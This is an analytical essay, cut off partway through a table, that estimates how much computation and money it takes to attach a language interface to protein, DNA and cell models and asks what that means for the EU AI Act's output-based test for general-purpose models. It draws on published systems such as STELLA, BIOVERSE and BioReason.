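# What it costs to add a language interface to a scientific AI model, and what that means for exemptions based on output type

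## Output-based exemptions and what attaching language to a scientific model involves

An output-based exemption frees an AI model from some limit or duty because of the kind of output it produces. The one discussed here covers models that cannot produce language. Large models of proteins, medical scans or the weather can take as much computing power to train as a small chatbot, but they produce molecular structures, image labels or forecast maps. A rule-maker worried about chatbots may therefore see little reason to hold them to the same limits.

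The weak point of such a rule is that a model's output type can change after training ends. Developers can retrofit a finished scientific model by adding language input, language output or both. If a retrofit costs very little, a developer could train an enormous model under the lighter regime and add language afterwards. The only difference between an exempt model and a covered one would then be the order in which the developer did the work. The exemption is much harder to get around if a retrofit costs about as much as training a chatbot from scratch.

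### The European test

The clearest rule of this type in force is European. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check a model against that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers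 also called weights) on a large amount of data.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, specifically to simulate weather patterns or physical systems. If the model cannot generate text, speech, images from text or video from text, the test still suggests that it falls outside the category, and a narrow range of tasks would confirm this. The Commission explained that it singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." (A modality is a type of data, such as text, sound or protein sequence.) Language output therefore serves as a proxy for breadth of capability, which is what the Act is about but is harder to measure.

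The Commission allowed for cases where the test is a poor stand-in for generality. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that outputs text is not general-purpose if all it does well is transcribe speech. A model that fails the test can also still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and handles a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

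Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties, such as evaluating the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above 10^25 FLOP. Neither set of duties applies to a model that is not general-purpose, whatever its size.

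ESM3, a protein model, is the case that critics of the test cite most. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company's announcement of the model, the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared it with the Act and the guidelines and concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. (They attach the 10^24 figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The developer gives it for the largest, so it does not settle whether the small one passes 10^23.)

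Hopkins (2025) suggested in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that such models could be covered without changing the rules, because the test requires "language" without specifying human language, and ESM3 arguably reads and writes the language of proteins. That reading is strained because, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, the Commission's explanation mentions speech and communication, which fit human language and little else. Hopkins's alternative, the exception for models of unusual generality, has firmer support in the text, but the Commission would have to argue that breadth within biology is enough.

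Hopkins and Qureshi both object that some exempt models are already dangerous, because a protein model could help someone design a pathogen without producing any text. The retrofit problem is separate, and would arise even for a harmless weather model if adding language turned it into something the rule was meant to cover.

Drafters of a training moratorium could face the same choice. Such a moratorium is a law or treaty that forbids developers to train AI models using more than a set amount of computation, for a fixed period or until certain conditions are met. Its drafters would mostly have in mind systems that can plan, persuade or carry out AI research, but a limit on computation alone would also stop large models for drug design, diagnosis and forecasting. Exempting models without language is a simple way to let that work continue.

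### What scientific models take in and put out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per residue. ESM3 takes in up to three descriptions of a protein: the string, the three-dimensional shape and the function. EvolutionaryScale converted all three into discrete symbols, hid some of the symbols during training, and had the model predict the missing ones. Users likewise supply the parts they know and let the model fill in the rest. They can enter the function as a keyword from a prepared list, such as the name of a family of enzymes. These keywords are the closest ESM3 comes to human language, and users can't ask it a question in a sentence or get a sentence back.

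An imaging model takes in a grid of brightness values, two-dimensional for an X-ray and three-dimensional for a CT scan. Its output may be a diagnosis from a fixed list or an outline of a tumour. A weather model takes in temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at several heights above thousands of points around the globe, and predicts the same quantities some hours later. Forecasters feed the result back in to predict further ahead.

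All of these models convert their input into long lists of numbers, called representations, before producing their normal output. Training shapes these lists to capture what matters for the task. For example, two proteins with similar functions tend to get similar lists even when their amino acid sequences differ. A retrofit usually uses these lists and ignores the model's normal output.

### One question, from protein to answer

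A biologist with a protein sequence might want to ask what the protein does. The standard method for building a system that can answer in writing comes from chatbots that accept photographs as input. *BIOVERSE* (Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to proteins, small molecules and measurements of gene activity in single cells. The method has three parts.

The sequence first goes into the scientific model, which is called the encoder in this role because the builders want only its representations. In *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), the encoder is a protein model called ESM-C, which produces 2,560 numbers for every residue. Tsou and colleagues averaged or otherwise pooled the numbers into one list for the whole protein.

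A language model cannot use those numbers directly. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into its own list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, the openly available language model that Lu and colleagues chose, each list has 4,096 numbers. A projection layer between the two models converts the encoder's output into this format. In its simplest form, the layer multiplies the encoder's list by a table of 2,560 by 4,096 weights. The table has about 10.5 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the language model's eight billion. Tsou and colleagues used a slightly deeper version with three layers.

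The converted lists then replace a marker in the biologist's question, so the language model receives something like "What does this protein do?" with the protein inserted among the words. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for any prompt.

None of this works until someone trains the projection layer, which starts out with random weights. Training needs paired data, meaning examples that match a scientific input with text about it. For proteins, Tsou and colleagues took sequences from the public database UniProtKB along with standard descriptions of their function, and kept only descriptions with experimental support. In the first stage of training they kept both the encoder and the language model frozen, which means that their weights did not change. For each protein they measured how probable the language model found the correct description, token by token, and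 adjusted the projection layer to make it more probable. In symbols, they minimised

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | z, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where t is the description, q the question and z the converted protein. The frozen language model still has to run on every example, and the corrections have to travel back through it to reach the projection layer. Training ten million weights can therefore take far more computation than the number suggests.

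In the second stage, Tsou and colleagues also let the language model adapt a little, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA is the most common kind of adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. A layer's new weights are W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the original table of weights and ΔW is a correction made by multiplying two thin tables. If the original table is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables 16 numbers wide hold 131,000 between them, less than one per cent as many. This width is called the "rank", and developers can choose it. Lu and colleagues used a rank of 256 throughout Qwen3-8B, which gave them about 700 million trainable weights, close to a tenth of the model, so an adapter need not be tiny. LoRA also works inside scientific models. In *MambaPhase*, a system for classifying proteins, the developers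 applied it to the last layer of the protein model ESM-2 because full retraining would have taken too much computing power.

The system can fail without the second stage. Tsou and colleagues tried a first stage that takes less compute, skipping the language model and pulling each converted protein towards a numerical summary of its description. With that stage alone, the system's answers to four types of protein question averaged 0.01 when scored by another language model. After a short second stage with LoRA, the average was 0.33. The same eight-billion-parameter language model scored 0.03 when given the protein only as a string of letters, and a text-only model fifteen times its size scored 0.07. Automatic scoring is a rough measure, but the gap is wide and suggests that using a larger language model does not make up for the lack of an encoder.

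RumiFold departs from the standard design after the projection layer. Lu and colleagues also trained the language model to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape in two extra passes before it processes the question, so their system is more ambitious than a plain retrofit.

### Language input is not language output

The biologist's question involved language as both input and output, but a system can accept language without producing it. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) built Prompteina by making Complexa, a model that generates protein structures, respond to written requests. A user can ask for a certain overall fold, a number of internal bonds or a site that binds to a target molecule. Two frozen language models turn the request into numbers, and small trained layers feed those numbers into the protein generator. The connection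 in BIOVERSE runs in the opposite direction. Prompteina still outputs a structure and a sequence, and it cannot explain its design or answer a question about it.

Under the wording of the EU test, Prompteina falls outside because it does not generate language, and the test lists text-to-image and text-to-video but not text-to-protein. It would stay outside at any size unless the Commission invoked the exception for unusual generality. Yet language input alone changes what people, and other AI systems, can do with a scientific model. Lee and colleagues had a language-model agent research a human protein for which nobody had reported a designed binder and write the requests to Prompteina. They tested 89 designs in the laboratory, and nine bound to the target. Specialists in protein design ran the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do, but it shows that a test based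 only on output can miss a substantial change in how a model is used.

### Three routes to a written answer

The best documented way to add a language interface is to join the scientific model to an existing language model, as Tsou and colleagues did. This saves money because someone else has already paid to train the language model in grammar, facts and some reasoning, and has often published the weights.

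A developer could instead retrain the scientific model itself to write text. The model would need a vocabulary of words and a great deal of ordinary prose to learn from, and it might lose some of its scientific skill. The European Commission's guidelines include training compute estimates for seven language models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A protein or weather model that had to learn language from scratch to the same standard would presumably need a similar amount, which is around or above the EU threshold even without the scientific training. Some developers start with a language model instead. Tsou and colleagues cite TxGemma, whose developers trained an existing language model further on proteins and molecules written out as text.

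The third possibility is to let the language model call the scientific model as a tool, which doesn't require training either model. The language model submits a sequence, gets back a prediction and writes up the result. Lu and colleagues object that the language model then works from "lossy text summaries", without access to the richer representations inside the scientific model. This is a real limitation, though for many questions a summary may be all the user needs.

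### The question in testable form

Whether an output-based exemption can remain effective despite retrofits depends partly on how much computation a retrofit adds, measured as a share of the computation that the exemption let through. For the Commission's 10^24 FLOP weather model, a retrofit of 10^22 FLOP would add one per cent, which would not deter any developer. The total computation, including the original training of both models, is much larger and may matter to a regulator, but a developer who downloads a free language model does not have to perform all of it.

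The other question is whether the finished system has the abilities whose absence justified the exemption. The Commission describes these as the abilities to communicate, store knowledge and reason through language. An attached language model already has all three, so a fluent answer proves very little. The system has to apply those abilities to what the scientific model has learned, and answer questions about a protein, a scan or a storm that the language model could not have answered alone.

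## Calculating the cost from model size, data and hardware

The computation a retrofit adds depends on how large the models are, how many tokens they process and which weights the developer trains. Developers publish enough of this information for outsiders to estimate the added computation with a few multiplications. The projection layer accounts for the smallest share of it.

### The size of the projection layer

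The size of a linear projection layer is the encoder's width (the length of each list of numbers it outputs) times the language model's width, which is 4,096 for Qwen3-8B. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) gives the widths of protein models built like ESM-2, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* gives 960 for the smallest ESM-C model. The table also includes two versions of Evo 2, a family of DNA models.

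| Encoder | Parameters | Width | Weights in a projection layer to Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 150 million | 640 | 2.6 million |
| ESM-C | 300 million | 960 | 3.9 million |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 1,280 | 5.2 million |
| Evo 2 | 1.1 billion | 1,920 | 7.9 million |
| Evo 2 | 40.3 billion | 8,192 | 33.6 million |

The largest encoder here has about 270 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its projection layer is only 13 times as big. That layer has less than half a per cent as many weights as Qwen3-8B, yet training it takes about two thirds as much compute as training Qwen3-8B itself on the same text.

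### Why a tiny layer is expensive to train

The usual estimate for training a language model is

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The European Commission recommends this formula in the annex to its guidelines. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the six comes from.

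Running the model forwards takes two operations per weight for each token, because the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. The other four operations come from working out how to improve the model. Suppose a layer turns its input x into an output y = Wx, where W is its table of weights. Training starts from the error in the final answer and works backwards, so by the time it reaches this layer it has produced g, a list of how much the error would change if each number in y changed slightly. The computer then does two more multiplications, each as large as the forward one:

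- Wᵀg, the gradient of the activations, which carries the correction back to the layer before;
- gxᵀ, the gradient of the weights, which gives the change to make in W.

Each takes another two operations per weight, which brings the total to six.

Freezing the language model keeps W fixed, so training no longer has to compute gxᵀ. It still has to compute Wᵀg, which carries the correction back to the projection layer. This reduces the compute from 6PD to 4PD.

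For Qwen3-8B, 4P is 32 billion FLOP per token. A projection layer of 10.5 million weights adds about 42 million, a negligible amount. Adapters require six operations per weight because the developer trains them in full. The 700 million adapter weights that Lu and colleagues used in RumiFold would bring the total to about 36 billion FLOP per token, compared with 48 billion for training the whole model.

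Freezing therefore saves at most a third of the computation. It saves a larger share of memory, because a standard training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes. This memory saving is a large part of why retrofits fit on one GPU. A retrofit saves far more computation by using a smaller D, the number of training tokens. One of the language models in the Commission's annex has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A retrofit that uses 36 million tokens processes a millionth as many, since the language model can already write and only has to learn to read a new kind of input.

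Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds roughly 2PD, so the GPU does about 6PD of work even though the language model is frozen. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of their estimates, so 4PD is the right figure to compare with its thresholds.

### Why the encoder adds little

No correction has to travel through a frozen encoder, because there is nothing on its far side to train. It only runs forwards, at a cost of 2EN, where E is its number of parameters and N the number of residues, DNA letters or other units it reads. Leaving out the small terms for the projection layer and adapters, the whole added cost is

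added cost ≈ 2EN + 4PD

A frozen encoder also gives the same output for the same protein every time, so a developer can run it once on each example, store the results and reuse them in every pass through the training data.

*C3P* (2026) describes a system that matches bacterial proteins with the DNA that controls them, and includes a worked example. Its developers ran the 150-million-parameter ESM-2 encoder on 26 million proteins and counted each as 1,024 residues, the maximum length. That comes to 2 × 1,024 × 26 million × 150 million, or 8.0 × 10^18 FLOP. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the encoder's original training at about 10^21 FLOP, so encoding the proteins took less than one per cent as much computation as training the encoder.

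Storage can become a tighter limit than compute. At two bytes per number, one averaged list for each of those proteins would take up about 33 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but a separate list for every residue could take up 34 terabytes. A developer who wants that much detail for a very large collection may prefer to rerun the encoder on each pass, which takes 2EN operations each time.

### One training run, estimated in two ways

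To compare training recipes, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 systems that answer questions about DNA, gene activity and proteins (*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, 2026). The protein systems combined the smallest ESM3 model as a frozen encoder, a linear projection layer, and a Qwen3 language model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and LoRA adapters. Each protein fine-tuning run used one H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, for up to three days.

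The European Commission accepts two methods of estimating training computation. The hardware method multiplies what the machines could have done by how busy they were:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the share of that speed achieved in practice. In its own example with H100s, the Commission used a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the protein run comes to

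1 × 259,200 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The architecture method uses token counts instead. Fesser and colleagues used up to 20,000 examples, each capped at 10,000 tokens of text and 2,000 residues. Each residue takes up one position in the language model's input, so it counts as one token. If every example reached both caps, one pass through the data would be 20,000 × 12,000, or 240 million tokens. For the 1.7-billion-parameter language model, 4PD is 4 × 1.7 billion × 240 million, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The encoder adds 2 × 1.4 billion × 40 million residues, or about 10^17 FLOP. The total is roughly 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about one-seventieth of the hardware estimate, even though it assumes that every example was as long as possible.

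Much of the gap comes from repeated passes over the data. The "up to three days" figure has to cover the longest runs, which went through the data 32 times. For the four-billion-parameter language model, 32 passes over 20,000 examples of maximum length would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate from hardware. That calculation is probably too high, because real examples are usually much shorter than the maximum and, according to the appendix, these repeated runs used only a fifth of the data.

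The GPU was probably also idle much of the time. Before attaching an encoder, Fesser and colleagues trained some of the language models on 200,000 biology documents of at most 1,024 tokens each, read once. Even at the full 6PD, this training took at most 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP for the larger model. They list these runs too as taking up to three days on one H100. A run that lasted the full three days would have used about 2% of the chip's peak speed, which is plausible for a small academic job that processes one example at a time. Three days may also have been a limit set in advance, with most runs finishing sooner.

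The hardware figure is best treated as an upper limit. A single pass through the protein data probably took between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, and the longest runs perhaps a few times 10^19. Estimates for large training runs tend to agree much more closely. For example, *ProtModernBERT* gives two estimates for the 150-million-parameter ESM-2, one from 6PD and one from a comparison with a similar model, and they differ by about a tenth. The comparisons below all use the hardware figure of 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so they make retrofits appear to need more compute than they probably do.

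Some developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the system writes several answers to each question and is trained to favour the better ones. Fesser and colleagues did this for proteins on one H200, a later chip with the same peak speed, for up to seven days. The hardware formula gives at most another 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP for this stage. The two stages together total less than 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

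### Compared with training the original models

The European Commission estimates 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for its language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the same size as the smaller language model in the protein runs. The upper bound on compute for a protein run is about 2,900 times lower.

Scientific models vary far more in cost. The figures for the two smallest models in the table below come from *ProtModernBERT*. Those for Evo 2 come from applying 6PD to its published model sizes and token counts.

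| Scientific model | Parameters | Training FLOP | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | 150 million | 1.0 × 10^21 | 13% |
| AMPLIFY (proteins) | 120 million | 1.6 × 10^21 | 8% |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^21 | 2% |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| xTrimo (proteins) | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 0.02% |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 0.01% |
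| Evo 2 (DNA) | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 0.006% |

Adding language to a small encoder can take a noticeable fraction of the compute used to train the original model. But an output-based exemption makes no difference to a model of 10^21 FLOP, which is a hundred times below the Commission's threshold with or without language. The exemption matters for the models at the bottom of the table, where adding language takes about 0.01 per cent of the original compute.

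6PD underestimates the computation used to train ESM3 if D counts only unique tokens. EvolutionaryScale lists 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens, which would give 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the figure in the table. The model evidently saw many of those tokens more than once. Qureshi and colleagues gave the large model's total for the smallest ESM3 as well, but by the same formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would have needed about 127 trillion tokens to use that much computation, or 165 passes over the unique data. Even reaching 10^23 FLOP would have taken 15 passes, so the smallest ESM3 is very likely below the Commission's threshold.

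Fesser and colleagues did not connect the largest models, so the bottom rows of the table are extrapolations. The projection layer barely grows with the encoder, as shown above, and the language model can stay the same, but encoding takes more compute. Running the 98-billion-parameter ESM3 over 40 million residues would take 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which raises the ceiling from 1.3 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. A larger encoder would also need more GPUs to hold it in memory, but only during encoding.

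A developer who wanted a better interface would presumably use a larger language model and more data, but a retrofit of this type would run out of good data long before it used even one per cent of ESM3's training compute, which is about 10^22 FLOP. A retrofit with an eight-billion-parameter language model would have to process more than 300 billion tokens to use that much. With 70 billion parameters, it would still take 38 billion tokens, or 19 million examples of 2,000 tokens each. The collection from which Fesser and colleagues drew their protein examples, which covers only proteins with experimental or curated evidence of function, has 133,492 entries.

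### The cost in dollars

On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per hour, and the median advertised price that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, renting one H100 for three days would cost between $197 and $254.

At the same rates and 50% utilisation, training the Commission's 1.7-billion-parameter language model again would take about 208,000 GPU-hours and cost $570,000 to $730,000. Training ESM3 again would cost $1.6 million to $2.1 million, and training the largest Evo 2 model again would cost $3.5 million to $4.5 million. These estimates cover hardware rental for one successful run and exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

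Failed attempts add to the cost of a retrofit too, since few developers choose the right settings the first time. The main items in Fesser and colleagues' compute budget, including reinforcement learning and evaluations, add up to about 124 GPU-days. That is $8,000 to $10,500 if every GPU is priced as an H100, or at most 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP. This total reflects a research group's spending better than the price of one run does, but most of it went on comparing recipes, and a developer who follows the published results could skip much of that. Staff salaries would almost certainly cost more than the computing.

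### Three ways of counting

All these comparisons include only the computation used in adding the language interface, because a developer who already has a scientific model and can download a language model needs no other computation.

The combined total also includes the computation used to train both original models. For the largest ESM3 and a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, this is 1.07 × 10^24 plus 3.7 × 10^23, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With the largest Evo 2 instead of ESM3, it is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The retrofit is too small to change these rounded totals, but a larger language model can increase them substantially. One with eight billion parameters, trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, would add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by itself, more than ESM3. The European Commission uses this kind of count when it assesses whether a general-purpose model presents systemic risk, so a developer who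 builds existing weights into a new model has to include the computation used to train them.

Combined cost is a reasonable measure of what went into the finished system, but it overstates how hard the system was to build if the developer downloaded the language model.

A third count assumes that no trained language model is available, so the developer has to train one before connecting it. The compute needed to add language then rises from 1.3 × 10^20 to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 35% of the compute used to train ESM3 or 16% of that used for the largest Evo 2. Using the language model in the Commission's annex that took the least compute to train, the total would be 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7% of ESM3's training compute. Using the one that took the most, it would be 61%. An exemption would be much more robust in this case, because adding language would require a second large training run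 that a regulator could limit and perhaps detect.

That world no longer exists for models of this size, because Qwen3 and many others are free to download and a new rule cannot retrieve the copies. The third count is still useful for a moratorium, because it shows how much of the low price depends on existing language models. A moratorium could stop developers from training better ones. Retrofits would then stay cheap, but their quality would depend on the language models released before the moratorium began.

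### Teaching the scientific model itself to write

A developer could avoid the separate language model by training the scientific model on text. In that case P is the size of the scientific model and D is the amount of text it takes to learn a language. The full 6PD applies because this training changes the scientific model's weights.

Nobody knows exactly how much text a protein or DNA model would need to learn language, but existing language models give a range. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and wrote fluent prose, though it was weak by today's standards. Most of the language models in the Commission's annex were trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens.

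| Text used | Largest ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | Largest Evo 2 (40.3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 3.3 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 36 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The lowest figure for ESM3 is about 1,400 times the upper limit for a protein run with a ready-made language model. With 3.3 trillion tokens, teaching ESM3 to write would take more computation than its original training did.

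The models' designs could raise these figures. ESM3 learned to fill in hidden symbols anywhere in a protein, but a language model writes from left to right, so ESM3's developer would have to change the training task as well as the vocabulary. Evo 2 already predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and it reads data as bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it could take in English without a new vocabulary. But a typical English token is about four bytes long, so Evo 2 would need roughly four times the computation in the table to read the same text. Any scientific data that the developer adds to preserve the model's knowledge of biology also increases D.

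These estimates could be too high, because training on proteins or DNA might teach a model general abilities, such as tracking patterns over long distances, that help it learn a language faster. The effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even with a tenfold reduction in text, the lowest estimate for ESM3 would stay above 10^22 FLOP. A developer with no language model to download would usually do better to train a small separate one and connect it, because training ESM3 itself on text passes every token through all 98 billion of its parameters, and writing well doesn't require that many.

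### The cost of making paired data

Paired data is the remaining expense. Databases supply short descriptions of many proteins, but developers need longer examples to train a system to explain its reasoning, and they often have a language model write them. Fesser and colleagues used DNA examples that include explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The explanations average 304 words, and each traces how a mutation disturbs a chain of molecular interactions and leads to a disease.

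Writing requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token read or written. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so suppose that the writing model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Suppose also that it reads 1,000 tokens of background for each example and writes 400, which is about 300 words. For 20,000 examples the cost is

2 × 10^11 × 1,400 × 20,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

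That is a few per cent of the ceiling for a protein run. Even at 10% utilisation, it would take about 16 H100-hours and cost around $50 at October prices. A company selling access to its model would charge more than the computing cost, but generating explanations for all 133,492 proteins in the larger collection would still take only about 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

Developers often generate more examples than they keep. When the data is not public, the European Commission counts the discarded examples towards the cumulative total. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Keeping one in ten would raise the compute for generating 20,000 training examples to 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, still less than half the ceiling for the training run. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a developer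 who downloads somebody else's public explanations can report zero compute for generating them.

A FLOP count does not include the cost of establishing the facts in the examples. A language model can expand a database entry into a paragraph of explanation, but the entry comes from laboratory work. For well-studied proteins, biologists have already done that work and published it. Where they have not, a developer would have to pay for new experiments.

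## Reported costs for protein, DNA and cell models

Most developers who describe their hardware used a single machine with one to eight GPUs, and the computing they report is close to the estimates above. The builds differ far more in the amount of paired data, which ranges from about 1,000 examples to tens of millions. Nearly all of this data comes from public archives that other people spent decades assembling.

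### STELLA: 51 hours on eight GPUs

*STELLA* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful account of computing time. The system it describes takes a protein's sequence and three-dimensional shape and describes the protein's function in prose. It connects the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, to Meta's openly available language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through a single linear projection layer.

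Xiao and colleagues kept ESM3 frozen throughout. They first trained only the projection layer, for three passes through the data, which took about 10.5 hours. They then trained the projection layer and all the language model's weights for six passes, which took about 40.5 hours. The total is 51 hours on eight A100s (the Nvidia data-centre GPU that preceded the H100), or 408 GPU-hours. Their list of settings gives four GPUs for the first stage, which would lower the total to 366 GPU-hours.

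The hardware method gives about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP for 408 A100-hours at half of peak speed. This is slightly less than twice the ceiling for a protein fine-tuning run by Fesser and colleagues. At October's prices, renting H100s for the same number of hours would cost between $1,120 and $1,440, and A100s are usually cheaper.

The training set held roughly 248,000 proteins with written descriptions of their function from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to reword the question "Please describe the function of the protein" in about 100 ways, and checked each version by hand. Another language model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, turned a fifth of the descriptions into short dialogues to train the system for conversation.

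STELLA picked a protein's function correctly from four options 81% of the time, or 76% when the options appeared in several shuffled orders. In a separate test, it named enzymes correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best earlier specialised models. The language interface therefore didn't reduce its accuracy on that task.

### Other protein and cell interfaces

*Prot2Text-V2* (Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues, 2025) used the same language model and nearly the same proteins, but a larger encoder, the three-billion-parameter ESM-2. The first 12 passes through the data trained the system to bring each converted protein closer to a numerical summary of its description, taken from halfway through the language model's layers. The next 24 passes trained it to write the descriptions. Both the encoder and the language model received LoRA adapters, so the encoder was not completely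 frozen. Training again used one machine with eight A100s.

Prot2Text-V2 reproduced the database description word for word for 39% of test proteins, compared with 21% for a version that received the amino acids as plain letters. Such high rates are possible because many Swiss-Prot descriptions are formulaic. Among the 4,203 test proteins that Xiao and colleagues took from Swiss-Prot, 16 have the identical description "May be involved in transcriptional regulation." For proteins that closely resembled one in the training set, BLAST, a sequence search program from 1990, beat Prot2Text-V2 by copying the relative's description. Prot2Text-V2 did better on proteins without close relatives, where such an interface is more useful.

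*PepLLM* (Qian, Tu and Xu, 2026) presents a narrower system, which describes how a protein binds a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). The system fills in a form with entries such as how deeply the peptide sits in the protein. Qian and colleagues combined the three-billion-parameter ESM-2 with Llama-3.1-8B and trained a projection layer and LoRA adapters on about 32,000 examples. They report using a single machine with several GPUs. After ten passes through the training data, PepLLM averaged 52.3% accuracy on five properties. A plain classifier attached to the same encoder, with no language model, averaged 54.2%, so the language model changed the format of the answer here but did not make it more accurate.

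BIOVERSE, the earlier example of the standard method, covers small molecules and single cells as well as proteins. Tsou and colleagues used Granite-8B, an IBM language model, and small frozen encoders, including one for proteins with 458 million parameters and another with eight million. BIOVERSE identified the cell type correctly 61% of the time, while Granite-8B alone, given a list of the cell's most active genes, was right 37% of the time. But a text-only model with 120 billion parameters reached 78% from the same kind of list, and LangCell, which matches cells to a fixed set of labels, reached 87%. On the protein tasks, BIOVERSE had easily beaten the same 120-billion-parameter model. Gene names appear throughout the biology literature, so a large language model can probably do much more with a list of them than with a string of amino acids.

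CellWhisperer, an earlier system for cells, links its language model to cell representations less directly. According to Tsou and colleagues, its developers trained representations of cells and of text to match, so that the system can look up relevant text for a cell. The language model then receives that text rather than the cell's representation.

### Systems trained to reason in steps

The systems above mostly describe their input. *BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain how a mutation leads to disease. Its language model takes a normal DNA sequence, a mutated copy, and text about the gene and its molecular pathway, then writes out its reasoning step by step and names the disease.

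*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the design of BioReason. The encoder is a frozen DNA model, either Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer, and the language model is Qwen3 with 1.7 or four billion parameters. Fallahpour and colleagues fine-tuned the system on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. Fesser and colleagues reused the BioReason data, with a training set of only about 1,000 examples. Their version, with the 1.1-billion-parameter Evo 2, reached roughly 90% accuracy on pathways seen in training. The interface is cheap partly because it handles a single type of question and receives much of the relevant biology as text.

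The successor, *BioReason-Pro*, joins ESM3 to Qwen3 to predict protein function. It comes from the Arc Institute, a California research institute that helped develop Evo 2. BioReason-Pro's data covers the 133,492 proteins mentioned earlier and includes each protein's function labels, organism, known domains (parts that recur across many proteins) and interaction partners. The system learns from reasoning that a language model wrote.

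Other models built on the same pattern include Evolla, which answers questions about proteins, and ChatNT, a conversational model for DNA, RNA and proteins.

The table also includes Prompteina, the protein-design model that accepts written requests, because it is by far the largest build with a reported computing time.

| Build | Scientific model | Language model | What the developers trained | Paired data | Reported training |
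|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer, frozen | Qwen3, 1.7 or 4 billion | Language side | About 1,000 examples from KEGG | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
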